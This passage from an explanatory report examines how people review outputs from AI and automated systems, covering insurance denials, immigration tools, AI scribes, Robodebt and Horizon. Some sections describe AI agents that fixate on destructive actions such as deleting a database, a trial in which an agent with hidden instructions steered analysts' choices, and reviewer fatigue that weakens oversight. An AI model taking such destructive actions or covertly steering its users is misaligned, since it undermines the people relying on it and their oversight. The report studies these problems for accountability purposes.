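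One of the refused claims was for a 350-dollar vitamin D test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, was a physician, and the test had confirmed a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying the records showed no earlier deficiency, though they could hardly have shown one without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the blood test. Cigna had estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal, so even if reviewers decided every appeal correctly, the company would learn of very few of its mistakes.

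Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and the courts have not yet decided whether the reviews were lawful. In March 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of California found that three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge the use of PxDx, because the evidence showed that their claims had never gone through it (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). A Cigna medical officer had stated that the company sends a separate letter after every PxDx refusal, and these three had received none. The plaintiffs argued that Cigna routinely hides its use of the process, but they produced no evidence of this.

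According to Cigna's (2025) formal answer to the complaint, the order also dismissed every plaintiff's claim for the unpaid benefits. The remaining plaintiffs could still argue that Cigna had broken its duties to them by using PxDx. As Courthouse News explained, a judge at this stage asks only whether the plaintiffs have stated a plausible legal claim, so nobody has yet had to prove the 1.2-second figure in court.

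By August 2026 the two sides were still collecting evidence. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) records that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. These documents may eventually show what the doctors had on their screens. The parties proposed 29 October 2026 as the date for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients, and the trial was then scheduled for 30 November 2027. A similar case about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

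### When rejecting takes more work

An officer expected to clear a claim every twenty seconds falls 18 claims behind by making one six-minute correction. Checking suspicions that turn out to be unfounded adds to the delay. If each suspicion takes two minutes to check and only one in four is right, each correction takes 14 minutes in total, enough time to clear 42 claims. An officer who approves every claim without checking avoids this delay, at least that day.

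The UK Home Office has built a difference of this kind into Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool that applies rules to people's records and recommends what officials should consider doing next. The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that the programme behind IPIC saves staff from searching for the next suitable action or record and leaves them more time for casework.

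Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes internal documents that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. Officials have to give an explanation when they reject a recommendation, but not when they accept one. The training materials mention recommendations on deportations, immigration bail conditions and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens who were already living in the UK stay there after Brexit.

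Asking officials to explain each rejection could show the Home Office which of its rules work badly, and might discourage officials from rejecting a recommendation out of prejudice. But accepting a recommendation to deport someone is also a decision about that person, and it can be just as mistaken. The Home Office could ask for a reason in both cases. Accepting would then no longer take less work than rejecting, although officials with a long backlog might soon paste in the same sentence every time.

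A second difference in the documents is harder to defend. Officials have longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance. Suppose an official accepts a recommendation to tighten someone's bail conditions, and a later medical report makes the conditions unsuitable. The official may no longer be able to change the answer in IPIC, whereas an official who had rejected the recommendation might still be able to accept it. A tool meant to protect people from mistakes would more naturally allow more time to reverse an acceptance, since acceptance can lead to action against them.

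Privacy International asks what would stop officials from rubber-stamping recommendations when they face "punishing targets and casework backlogs". The question is fair, but the documents describe the tool's design and do not show how often officials accept a wrong recommendation. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Extra work discouraged corrections in an annotation experiment reported by Bengio and colleagues, but child welfare staff in Allegheny County still departed from wrong risk scores when doing so took extra work, perhaps because they had other information that made the effort seem worthwhile.

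Outsiders can't easily settle the question for IPIC. The Home Office has refused to specify all the decisions for which the tool makes recommendations, saying that migrants could use the information to game the system. In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the regulator about IPIC and a second tool, used for reviewing electronic monitoring. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* concerns the large-scale processing of migrants' personal data.

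### Approving what an AI agent asks to do

People who work with AI agents meet all these conditions at once. An agent updating a company's software may stop every few minutes to ask permission to edit a file or run a command. Most requests are harmless, and the user is waiting for the work to be finished. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the user has to both complete a task and guard against the agent's mistakes, and that every refusal delays the task. They cite research in which experienced developers took shortcuts, such as trusting the agent to follow its plan or assuming that code was correct because it had passed its tests.

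They also warn of a longer-term risk, which they infer from how training works and do not claim to have measured. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback, and if that feedback includes approvals users gave without looking, training could reinforce the behaviour the users should have stopped.

*Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) recounts an interview that Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, gave to The Register. Brandwine said that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to hospital staff who run to every alarm on their first day and, after enough false ones, stop responding. This is an engineer's observation, not a measurement. Even a high approval rate would not prove that reviews had got worse, since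 most of the requests may deserve approval. Hembree adds that Amazon has a commercial interest in the argument, because customers can run many more agents on its cloud if no person has to approve each step.

Amazon's alternative is what Brandwine calls "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, and the activity log records which employee it acted for. If the agent writes a script that causes an outage, the employee who set it to work is still responsible. Amazon combines this with narrow permissions, automatic safeguards and complete logs. Brandwine also described agents that fixate on a destructive way of doing a task, such as deleting a database to upgrade it. Explaining to the agent why this would cause an outage worked much better than simply forbidding it.

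Mitchell and colleagues describe a different emphasis at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In its framework for agents, users keep control by giving instructions at the start, and the agent comes back to them when it needs their input. Fewer interruptions should mean less fatigue. But Mitchell and colleagues object that this approach overlooks what people need to stay attentive. A user who hears from an agent after an hour of silence has to work out what it has been doing before judging its next request. The agent also has to recognise when it needs help, so the user may never learn of a mistake it doesn't detect.

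Narrow permissions avoid some of these problems. If an agent has no permission to delete a database, a tired employee can't let it do so by mistake. This works best when the dangerous actions are of a different kind from the useful ones. The benefits agency's system has to be able to refuse claims, and the refusal based on the misread payslip requires the same permission as a correct refusal. The agency could hold back any claim in which the monthly income is several times higher than in the claimant's previous application. That rule would catch this payslip if the claimant had applied before, but someone would have to think of it first, and of another rule for the lease whose end date is on the second page.

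## What happens when AI writes the record and a person signs it

When the benefits officer approves the refusal based on the misread payslip, the officer also signs the letter and file note explaining it. An officer writing that letter would need to state the claimant's income and would probably open the payslip to find it. An officer given a finished letter already has a figure and can sign without opening the payslip, so AI drafting removes a reason to go back to the evidence.

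Someone who writes a record also decides what belongs in it. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, says doctors who work with AI move from making decisions to reviewing its output. The agency warns of functional fixedness, or difficulty thinking beyond the most obvious solution. A doctor who reads a plausible diagnosis in a draft may be less likely to consider a rarer one.

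AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, differ a great deal in what they include. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 studies of AI in clinical documentation. When different scribes covered the same encounter, only 35.8% of their statements were consistent. A doctor sees one of these versions and can correct what is in it, but isn't shown what another scribe would have included.

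Fluent wording hides mistakes. A tired doctor's note may contain half a sentence or a question mark beside a dose, a sign that the next reader should be careful, but AI writes a wrong dose as fluently as a right one. One speech-recognition system in the review changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. An orthodontist would probably notice that error, but 12 hours would have looked right to almost anyone who wasn't in the room.

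An omission is even harder to find, because it leaves no sentence to check. In a trial of an AI scribe in California, one draft left out a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. A doctor can notice such a gap only by remembering the conversation or going back to the recording. AHRQ suggests that doctors who rely on AI scribes may recall less about their patients, because people tend to remember what they have written themselves better than what they have only read.

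### What doctors change in a draft

In that trial, 31 volunteer doctors at the University of California, Davis, used the scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports how the doctors rated 356 drafts, usually on the day of the visit. They had no concerns about 68% of the drafts. They found omissions in 18%, invented information in 11.5%, and real information that the AI had misused or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error that the doctor thought could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One of these included an unplanned instruction for the patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain.

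The scribe's supplier measured how much the doctors edited the notes, although technical problems limited the note-by-note figures to 960 notes. Doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. Editing varied widely, with one doctor changing an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%.

The 14.9% of notes that doctors left unedited could all have been correct if about two thirds of the drafts had nothing wrong with them, so the figure doesn't measure how many notes went unchecked. Heavy editing doesn't prove careful checking either. A doctor can correct an error by changing "ten minutes" to "16 hours", but a doctor who dislikes the AI's style might replace fifty words and still miss a wrong dose. Taylor and colleagues did not match the errors that doctors reported with the edits they made, so the study can't show how many of the 19 dangerous errors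 stayed in patients' records.

When clinicians do edit, they mostly change medical content. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes from 73 clinicians at another Californian medical centre. Of 713 edited passages, 40% involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30% involved symptoms and 27% involved medication. Only 7% involved language style. In one example, the draft gave the dose of an epilepsy drug as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed "one pump" to 500 milligrams.

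These clinicians were clearly doing more than tidying the prose. However, the sample contained only edited notes, and Guo and colleagues compared each final note with the draft, not with the conversation. Mistakes that the clinicians left uncorrected would not have appeared in the results.

Review can remove most of the serious errors in some kinds of draft. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The benefit may not carry over fully to AI that summarises a conversation. Speech recognition often produces a word that makes no sense in context, and a reader can notice it without knowing what the patient said.

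The same review reports invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI notes, and omissions affecting 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Researchers classed 44% of the inventions and 16.7% of the omissions as major, meaning that they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. At those rates, a 40-sentence note drafted from a 200-sentence transcript would contain about 0.6 invented sentences and omit the content of about seven transcript sentences. That includes roughly 0.3 major inventions and 1.2 major omissions, so a reviewer would have about four times as many major omissions to find.

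The doctors at Davis reported a much more even split, with serious omissions in seven drafts and serious inventions in nine. The two sets of figures come from different systems and use different definitions of "serious", and the ratio depends on the lengths I have assumed for the transcript and note.

 Even so, it is what one would expect if doctors notice inventions more easily than gaps.

Notes that people write themselves have gaps too. In a direct comparison, AI was less likely than clinicians to leave something out but more likely to invent something. In nursing, 50.5% of the problems that patients and staff discussed never reached the record. A hospital that stopped using its AI scribe would have fewer invented details in its notes, but the notes would still be incomplete.

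### Faulty replies that doctors sent

It is hard to measure what share of AI errors doctors catch in an ordinary clinic, because nobody knows in advance which drafts are wrong. Biro and colleagues (2025) therefore ran a simulation in which they gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the replies contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed an average of about two thirds of the faulty replies, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use.

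The doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. They missed the errors in about 67% of the faulty drafts, so they must have edited roughly another 22% to 32% and sent them with the error still there. For example, a doctor might have added a kinder opening line above the wrong advice. A clinic that used edits as evidence of review would count these replies as reviewed.

With only twenty doctors and four errors, the study cannot give a precise catch rate for primary care. The rate could be higher when doctors know their patients, as these doctors did not, because a doctor who remembers someone's allergy is more likely to notice that a reply ignores it. It could be lower when errors are less frequent, because more than one in five drafts in the study was faulty and people tend to look less carefully when errors are rarer than that.

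If a clinic gives its doctors a second AI to help check the first one's work, they may miss more of its mistakes. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study by researchers from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people judged an AI's answers. Those working alone were right 62.5% of the time, and those with an AI assistant were right 61.7% or 64.5% of the time, depending on the assistant. But when the AI was wrong, people caught 36.7% of the mistakes on their own and only 20.6% with assistance. Overall accuracy barely changed because assistance improved their judgments when the AI was right.

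### A preference chosen by coin flip

All these studies rely on somebody knowing the right answer. Many official reports also contain judgements on which competent people could disagree, such as which measure of success to use. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), the AI company describes a randomised trial of how an agent influences such judgements. The full paper is by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*

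Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to expand the service or end it, and had set a threshold of a 3% to 4% gain in productivity. The analysts first had to make four decisions about method:

- They could measure productivity as yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost.
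- They could compare how farms changed after joining, or compare farms directly and adjust for their differences.
- They could estimate the effect on the farms that had joined, or on the whole membership.
- They could count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produced more.

Both options were defensible each time. But each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press. An analyst could therefore produce an estimate above or below the board's threshold without making a mistake.

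For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the strongest honest case for that option, without inventing data or concealing results, and to change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. An analyst therefore had about an 86% chance of choosing an option if the agent favoured it and a 14% chance if the agent favoured the alternative. This means the coin flip changed the choice in about 72% of cases (95% confidence interval 60% to 83%).

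When analysts had stated a preference before the agent gave its own, they changed their minds 60% of the time if the agent disagreed and 6% if it agreed, though there were only 38 such cases. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan, then accepted the agent's changes to two of the decisions with a one-line reply.

More often, the analyst had no earlier opinion to overturn. The German site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent stated its preference first in 77% of the decisions. In 39% of them, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. By contrast, the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment had made their own estimates two weeks before they saw the AI's.

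The agent's preference about the final recommendation, also set by coin flip, had less effect. Analysts recommended expanding the service 54% of the time when the agent favoured expansion and 36% when the agent opposed it, a difference that was not statistically significant. This should not reassure managers who let agents do the analysis and leave the final decision to a person. In an exploratory analysis, the preferences assigned for the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This is because the recommendation mostly depends on whether the estimate is above or below the threshold.

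### Whose reasons the analysts gave

Afterwards the analysts explained each choice in writing, without access to their conversation with the agent. In doing so, 77% repeated an argument the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

This does not make the analysts dishonest. They were asked why they had chosen one option over the other, and a good reason for measuring yield per hectare is still good if an AI thought of it. They also remembered most of their decisions accurately. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along. The agent made the case for only one side, but it did so openly and honestly, so headlines about AI "controlling" experts go too far.

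The written explanations would still mislead a reader who took them as evidence of independent judgement. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, a commentary on the trial, Turner (2026) concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. The analysts' confidence would not help the reader either, since those who had followed the agent every time averaged 71 on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who had departed from it at least once averaged 73.

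Even before AI, people did not reliably report such influence on their judgement. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. Both groups' valuations followed those prices equally closely. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the estate agents largely denied it and cited the property's features and their professional judgement.

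### How far the trial can be trusted

The 86% measures influence, not missed errors, since neither option was wrong. It comes from a single task with synthetic data and an agent instructed to take a side. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had two years' experience or less in analysis. An agricultural economist might have had firmer views on how to measure a farm's productivity. Herdagdelen and colleagues preregistered their analysis plan, but only after the first 17 participants had started.

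IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, adds that experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect. The trial had 50 participants, though, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between experienced and inexperienced analysts.

The agent still favored particular options when the researchers ran it without an assigned side, choosing the same five in 91% of runs. The trial assigned sides by coin flip, so the agent pushed different analysts in different directions. In ordinary use, it could push analysts in many offices the same way, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

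Banning the agent might have produced worse reports. Another 11 analysts chose to work without AI, and six of them (55%) made serious errors in their methods or code, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent (6%). Those working without AI also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65. A gap this large is unlikely to be chance, but because the analysts chose whether to use AI, the comparison cannot show that the agent prevented the errors. Those who declined may have been less skilled at coding, or different in some other way that affected their work.

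How people use an agent probably also matters. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals using the same agent to take a company's data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more to the agent finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts finished less, but they more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent produced.

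### Summaries in asylum and social care

A doctor who signs an AI-drafted note was present at the consultation, but an official who reads an AI summary of an asylum interview may never have met the applicant. The UK Home Office tested a tool that summarises interview transcripts and published its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* in 2025. The tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case, but the Home Office removed 9% of the summaries from the pilot because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript.

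Removing them was sensible, but the pilot therefore reveals little about what officials do with a faulty summary. Each reference leads to a passage in the transcript, which helps an official check what the summary contains but not find what it leaves out. Suppose an applicant mentions a second arrest near the end of a long interview, and the summary includes only the first. If the applicant describes both arrests at an appeal, an official who has read only the summary could mistake the second for a late addition and doubt the whole account.

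In social care, a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still misrepresent how much help someone needs. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took a London council's case notes on 617 people, created versions that differed only in the person's gender, and had several AI models summarise both. Google's Gemma described men's needs in stronger terms, using words such as "disabled" and "complex" more often. In one pair, it described an 84-year-old man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, and the woman with the same notes as independent despite her limitations.

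A social worker who checked the woman's summary against her file might find nothing to correct, because the woman did manage some things by herself. The difference appears only when someone compares the two summaries, and a real case file has no matching file for a person of the opposite sex. Rickman studied the wording of summaries, not decisions about care, so the effect on the help people receive is unknown. Meta's Llama 3 did not show the same pattern, which suggests that a council could avoid some of this bias by testing models before choosing one.

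### What a later reader cannot tell

Suppose a doctor reads another doctor's AI-drafted note, signed two years earlier, and finds nothing about weight loss. The patient may not have mentioned it, the first doctor may have judged it unimportant, or the AI may have left it out without the doctor noticing. The note looks the same in each case. Handwritten and typed notes always had such gaps, but a hurried note usually looked hurried. An AI-drafted note looks just as tidy when the doctor signed it without reading it. The same is true of police reports that AI drafts from body-camera audio.

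The new doctor might look for confirmation of the note in the referral letter and the letter to the patient. AI scribes can produce all three documents from one recording, so an early mistake may appear in each. Their agreement would then be no better evidence than one document alone. Checking the recording could reveal the mistake, but some products delete it automatically to protect the patient's privacy.

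That leaves the doctor who signed the note. Two years and several thousand consultations later, the doctor will probably reread it before answering, and may sincerely remember a visit at which nobody mentioned weight loss.

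## Why records that cannot be undone raise the stakes

The doctor who signed that note can still add a correction two years later, but if the scribe's software has deleted the recording, nothing remains to show what the correction should be. The note is then an irreversible record, meaning one whose effects nobody can fully undo. The obstacle in this case is technical, and originals can also be lost by accident. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* mentions a fault in the English courts service's computer systems that lost or overwrote evidence, or made it appear to be missing.

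The law can make a wrong decision final even when all the evidence survives. Suppose the claimant with the misread payslip has 30 days to appeal against the refusal but spends the first five weeks in hospital. On day 36 the payslip still shows that the agency was wrong, but an officer who agrees may no longer have the power to change the decision.

In other cases the evidence survives and the law allows a correction, but the correction comes too late to help much. Even if the agency pays all the rent money it owes, the claimant can't return to a flat where someone else now lives. Practical obstacles like this can also create legal ones, because a claimant who has lost the flat may never receive the letter that starts the appeal period.

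Institutions themselves make some decisions irreversible. In the Home Office's IPIC tool, officials have less time to reverse an acceptance than a rejection, and that time limit is a design choice.

### Permanent logs and permanent decisions

People can add entries to an append-only ledger but can't change or remove them. Bookkeepers have long worked similarly, cancelling a wrong entry with a second one and leaving the first visible. At the benefits agency, such a log could show that the AI read 11,200 dollars as a month's pay, that the officer approved the refusal after twenty seconds, and that a colleague corrected the figure in March. Nobody could erase the mistake afterwards, which helps the claimant and anyone who audits the agency.

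The refusal itself has to remain reversible. If a payment system sends money as soon as the ledger records the decision and cannot recall the payment, the log will accurately record any mistake, but nobody will be able to reverse it.

A permanent log can also keep an error in use. If the childcare agency's software reads only the first entry under "income", it will still use 11,200 dollars after the March correction. The benefits agency therefore has to preserve the old figure as evidence of what went wrong and make sure no other office takes it for the claimant's income.

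### How one wrong entry spreads

The childcare agency copied the 11,200 dollars as information from another public body, but the figure began as a program's guess about a number on a scan. Suppose a fraud team later compares records and notices that the same person told a third office they earn 1,400 dollars a month. The team opens an investigation, and its file lists two agencies that agree on the higher figure, although both got it from the same scan. Each office has more apparent support for the figure than the one before, yet nobody has looked at the payslip again.

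Karl Hopkins, who has worked in British policing and safeguarding, describes this pattern in *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*. Once a summary is in the file, the next reviewer tends to start from it instead of going back to the source. The person affected then has to disprove an account they did not write, often without being able to find out how it was produced. The claimant here is fairly lucky, because one payslip settles the matter. It is much harder to prove that you said something in an interview when the summary leaves it out.

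The agency's hurried officers leave 240 wrong records a month, or 1,440 in six months. If two other offices each copy every one of them, there will also be 2,880 wrong copies that the agency can't change and may not know about.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 and was meant to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It made hundreds of thousands of people disprove a calculation. The scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the official inquiry by Australia's financial regulator, APRA.

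People on benefits had reported their income each fortnight, while the tax office held figures for longer periods. The averaging calculation spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what people had reported. For example, someone might earn 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. Their income for the year would be 26,000 dollars, an average of 1,000 dollars a fortnight. They would truthfully report no income for 13 fortnights, but the calculation would make it look as if they had hidden 13,000 dollars. As with the misread payslip, the figure was correct but was applied to the wrong period.

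*Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for the inquiry, estimates that the government raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost $752 million, often through private debt collectors. Someone contesting a debt from 2010–11 might have needed payslips at least four years old from an employer that no longer existed.

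Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that some people could not respond to the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. The welfare agency could mark files to exclude vulnerable people from the scheme or give them more help, but it applied these markers inconsistently, and they often lapsed. Tribunals struck down income averaging in many individual cases, which helped the people who had appealed, but the government went on averaging everyone else's income.

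The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019. In 2020, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recounts, it reduced to zero all debts calculated wholly or partly by averaging. The New Daily (2023) put the 2020 settlement with the victims at 1.2 billion dollars. Reversing the debts took about four years and a class action, and it could not undo the distress. The Royal Commission, quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". *Accountability and justice* also found that many people had become less willing to deal with government services, so some may since have gone without help they were entitled to, which a refund does not correct.

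### Horizon

Subpostmasters run local Post Office branches in Britain, mostly as independent businesspeople. From 1999 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a Fujitsu system. Faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing from branches, and the Post Office held subpostmasters responsible for the shortfalls. More than 900 faced prosecution between 1999 and 2015. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports that many went to prison for theft and false accounting.

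The false accounting charges against subpostmasters show how much a signature on a computer's figures can matter. Subpostmasters had to sign off their accounts to keep trading. Some who could not explain a shortfall declared that their cash matched Horizon's figure, and prosecutors then treated the declaration as a crime. The computer scientist Harold Thimbleby describes in *Law reform driven by understanding computers* how an unreliable system, managers in denial and the rules of accountancy together produced a false story of fraud.

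Undoing the convictions has taken decades. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of them by statute, because individual appeals were too slow. In February 2026 Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that a woman in Northumberland whom the Post Office had prosecuted in 1998 had received a letter the previous Saturday overturning her conviction.

Other convictions, which rest on an earlier accounting program called Capture that branches ran from floppy disks, remain in dispute. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a record of Lords proceedings, Beamish describes the first Capture case to reach the Court of Appeal. The convicted woman has died, her elderly husband is waiting for the result, and the Post Office is opposing the appeal. Flinders (2026) reports in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*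 that an influential group has told the Post Office there is a "clear case" that the Capture convictions are unsafe.

The Department for Work and Pensions also prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters over benefits fraud, with support from the Post Office. In July 2026, critics were still accusing the department of delaying its reviews of those cases, according to *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (Flinders, 2026).

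### The presumption that the computer was right

English law made Horizon's figures hard to challenge. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer-produced document in court had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. Parliament repealed that test on the Law Commission's advice, and courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) traces the presumption to a 1997 Commission report, which borrowed it from an older rule about "mechanical instruments".

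The presumption is rebuttable. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that a defendant need only show that the software may not have been functioning correctly, and the other side must then prove that it was. Subpostmasters would have struggled to find such evidence because the fault logs belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office. Baroness Kidron asked the Lords in March 2026 how people could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence against them.

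Restoring the old test would not be enough by itself, because it was still in force in 1998, when the Post Office prosecuted the woman in Northumberland. A prosecutor who believes that a system works can usually find a witness to say so, and a court that hears only from that witness may be no better informed than one that presumes the system works.

Between January and April 2025, the ministry asked for evidence about reform. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption. According to Parallel Parliament, her amendment would have admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, and required the court to be satisfied that any other computer evidence was reliable. She withdrew it after the government indicated it would deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, the rulebook for criminal courts.

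The argument against going further is mostly about the burden it would create, because fraud, rape and driving cases all depend on computer evidence. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) refer to the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked. That worry is reasonable, but Chakrabarti's amendment would have required proof only after a reasonable challenge. Lord Arbuthnot also told the Lords, citing a letter from the minister, that France, Germany and India are stricter about computer evidence and that their criminal courts still function.

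The committee approved a narrower change, subject to adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who took part in the debate. The change would encourage people to comply with existing conditions for hearsay and other evidence from the same computer system. According to its *12 June 2026 minutes*, the committee agreed that its rules could not determine when expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption about computers is also common law, so the rules may not be able to do much more than encourage compliance.

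The next amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect on 5 October 2026 and did not change the part of the rulebook on hearsay. The presumption has therefore outlasted both the scandal and Chakrabarti's attempt to abolish it. Reform is also slow in the United States, where the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (May 2026) declined for now to recommend a new rule on machine-generated evidence and planned further study.

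### What carries over to AI

Robodebt used simple division and Horizon was conventional accounting software, so neither was AI in the modern sense. The two cases don't show how often AI systems make mistakes or how often reviewers miss them. They are still relevant to AI because of how the institutions treated the figures their systems produced. They accepted the figures as established, acted on them, and left the people harmed to prove them wrong.

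AI makes some errors harder to correct. Robodebt applied the same faulty method to everyone, so one decision could cancel all the debts. The benefits agency's system gets 300 claims wrong each month for many reasons, such as a misread payslip or a missed page of a lease. A court has no single rule to strike down, so somebody has to find the 300 claims among 10,000.

The presumption that a system was operating properly is also weaker evidence that a particular output is right when the system uses AI. Horizon was malfunctioning when it showed a shortfall that didn't exist, but the benefits agency's system can run exactly as its developers intended and still be wrong on 3% of claims. Probable Futures, a research project that responded to the ministry, calls both the presumption and the test it replaced outdated, because criminal justice now uses systems whose outputs are inherently uncertain.

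The ministry wants any reform to cover evidence generated by AI, but not messages or photographs that a device only stores. An AI-drafted police report might not fit either category. Software generates the text, but the report reaches court as an officer's signed statement, and a defendant may not know there is software to question.

### What an uncaught error costs

The loss from an error that gets past the reviewer has three parts:

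L = harm before correction + cost of correction + harm that remains

Suppose a British council wrongly refuses two people help with rent. The figures here are invented and include a price for distress. The first person already has a flat and a patient landlord. Three weeks of borrowing and worry cost them £1,200, the council spends £500 correcting the decision, and a late payment on their credit record does another £300 of harm.

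The second person needed the council's approval to secure a flat, and the landlord let it to someone else that afternoon. Two months in temporary accommodation cost them £3,000, and the correction cost the council £1,000. The person ended up in a more expensive flat further from work, which cost them £10,000 over the following years.

| | Reversible error | Irreversible error |
|---|---|---|
| Harm before correction | £1,200 | £3,000 |
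| Cost of correction | £500 | £1,000 |
| Harm that remains | £300 | £10,000 |
| Total loss | £2,000 | £14,000 |

Suppose the council introduces an audit that finds every wrong refusal within a few days. The first person's early harm falls from £1,200 to £200, which halves their total loss to £1,000. The second person's early harm falls from £3,000 to £500, but the flat is still gone, so their total loss falls only from £14,000 to £11,500.

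A check before the refusal goes out prevents all three kinds of harm whenever it catches the error, so its expected saving is the catch rate multiplied by L. With a catch rate of 20%, like that of the benefits officers who spend twenty seconds on a claim, it would save an average of £2,800 per irreversible error, slightly more than the perfect audit. For the reversible error, it would save £400, compared with £1,000 for the audit. Checking afterwards can therefore work well for mistakes that are easy to repair, but it is a poor substitute for checking beforehand when most of the loss comes from lasting harm. The EDPS likewise describes the time before an output takes effect as the "critical window" for human oversight.

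On the same figures, if the council's system is wrong on 3% of claims and reviewers catch half of the errors, checking a claim in advance prevents an average loss of £30 when errors are reversible (3% × 50% × £2,000) and £210 when they are not. A careful half-hour check could therefore cost more than it saves when errors are reversible, but be well worth the cost when they are not.

Advance checks can also do irreversible harm. If the council takes two days to check every urgent claim, some landlords will stop waiting, and people whose claims the AI had approved correctly will lose their flats. The council would have to weigh those losses against the errors the checks prevent. It would also need some audits, since reviewers can't report the errors they missed.

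An institution may not know which term is largest until long afterwards. The cost of correction can include much more than staff time. Beamish told the Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money defending its position on Horizon. For someone who went to prison, any figure for the harm that remains is partly arbitrary. The formula still helps with the choice between checking before and checking after, because that choice depends on whether the remaining harm is large, not on its exact value.

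### How many of an AI agent's actions are irreversible

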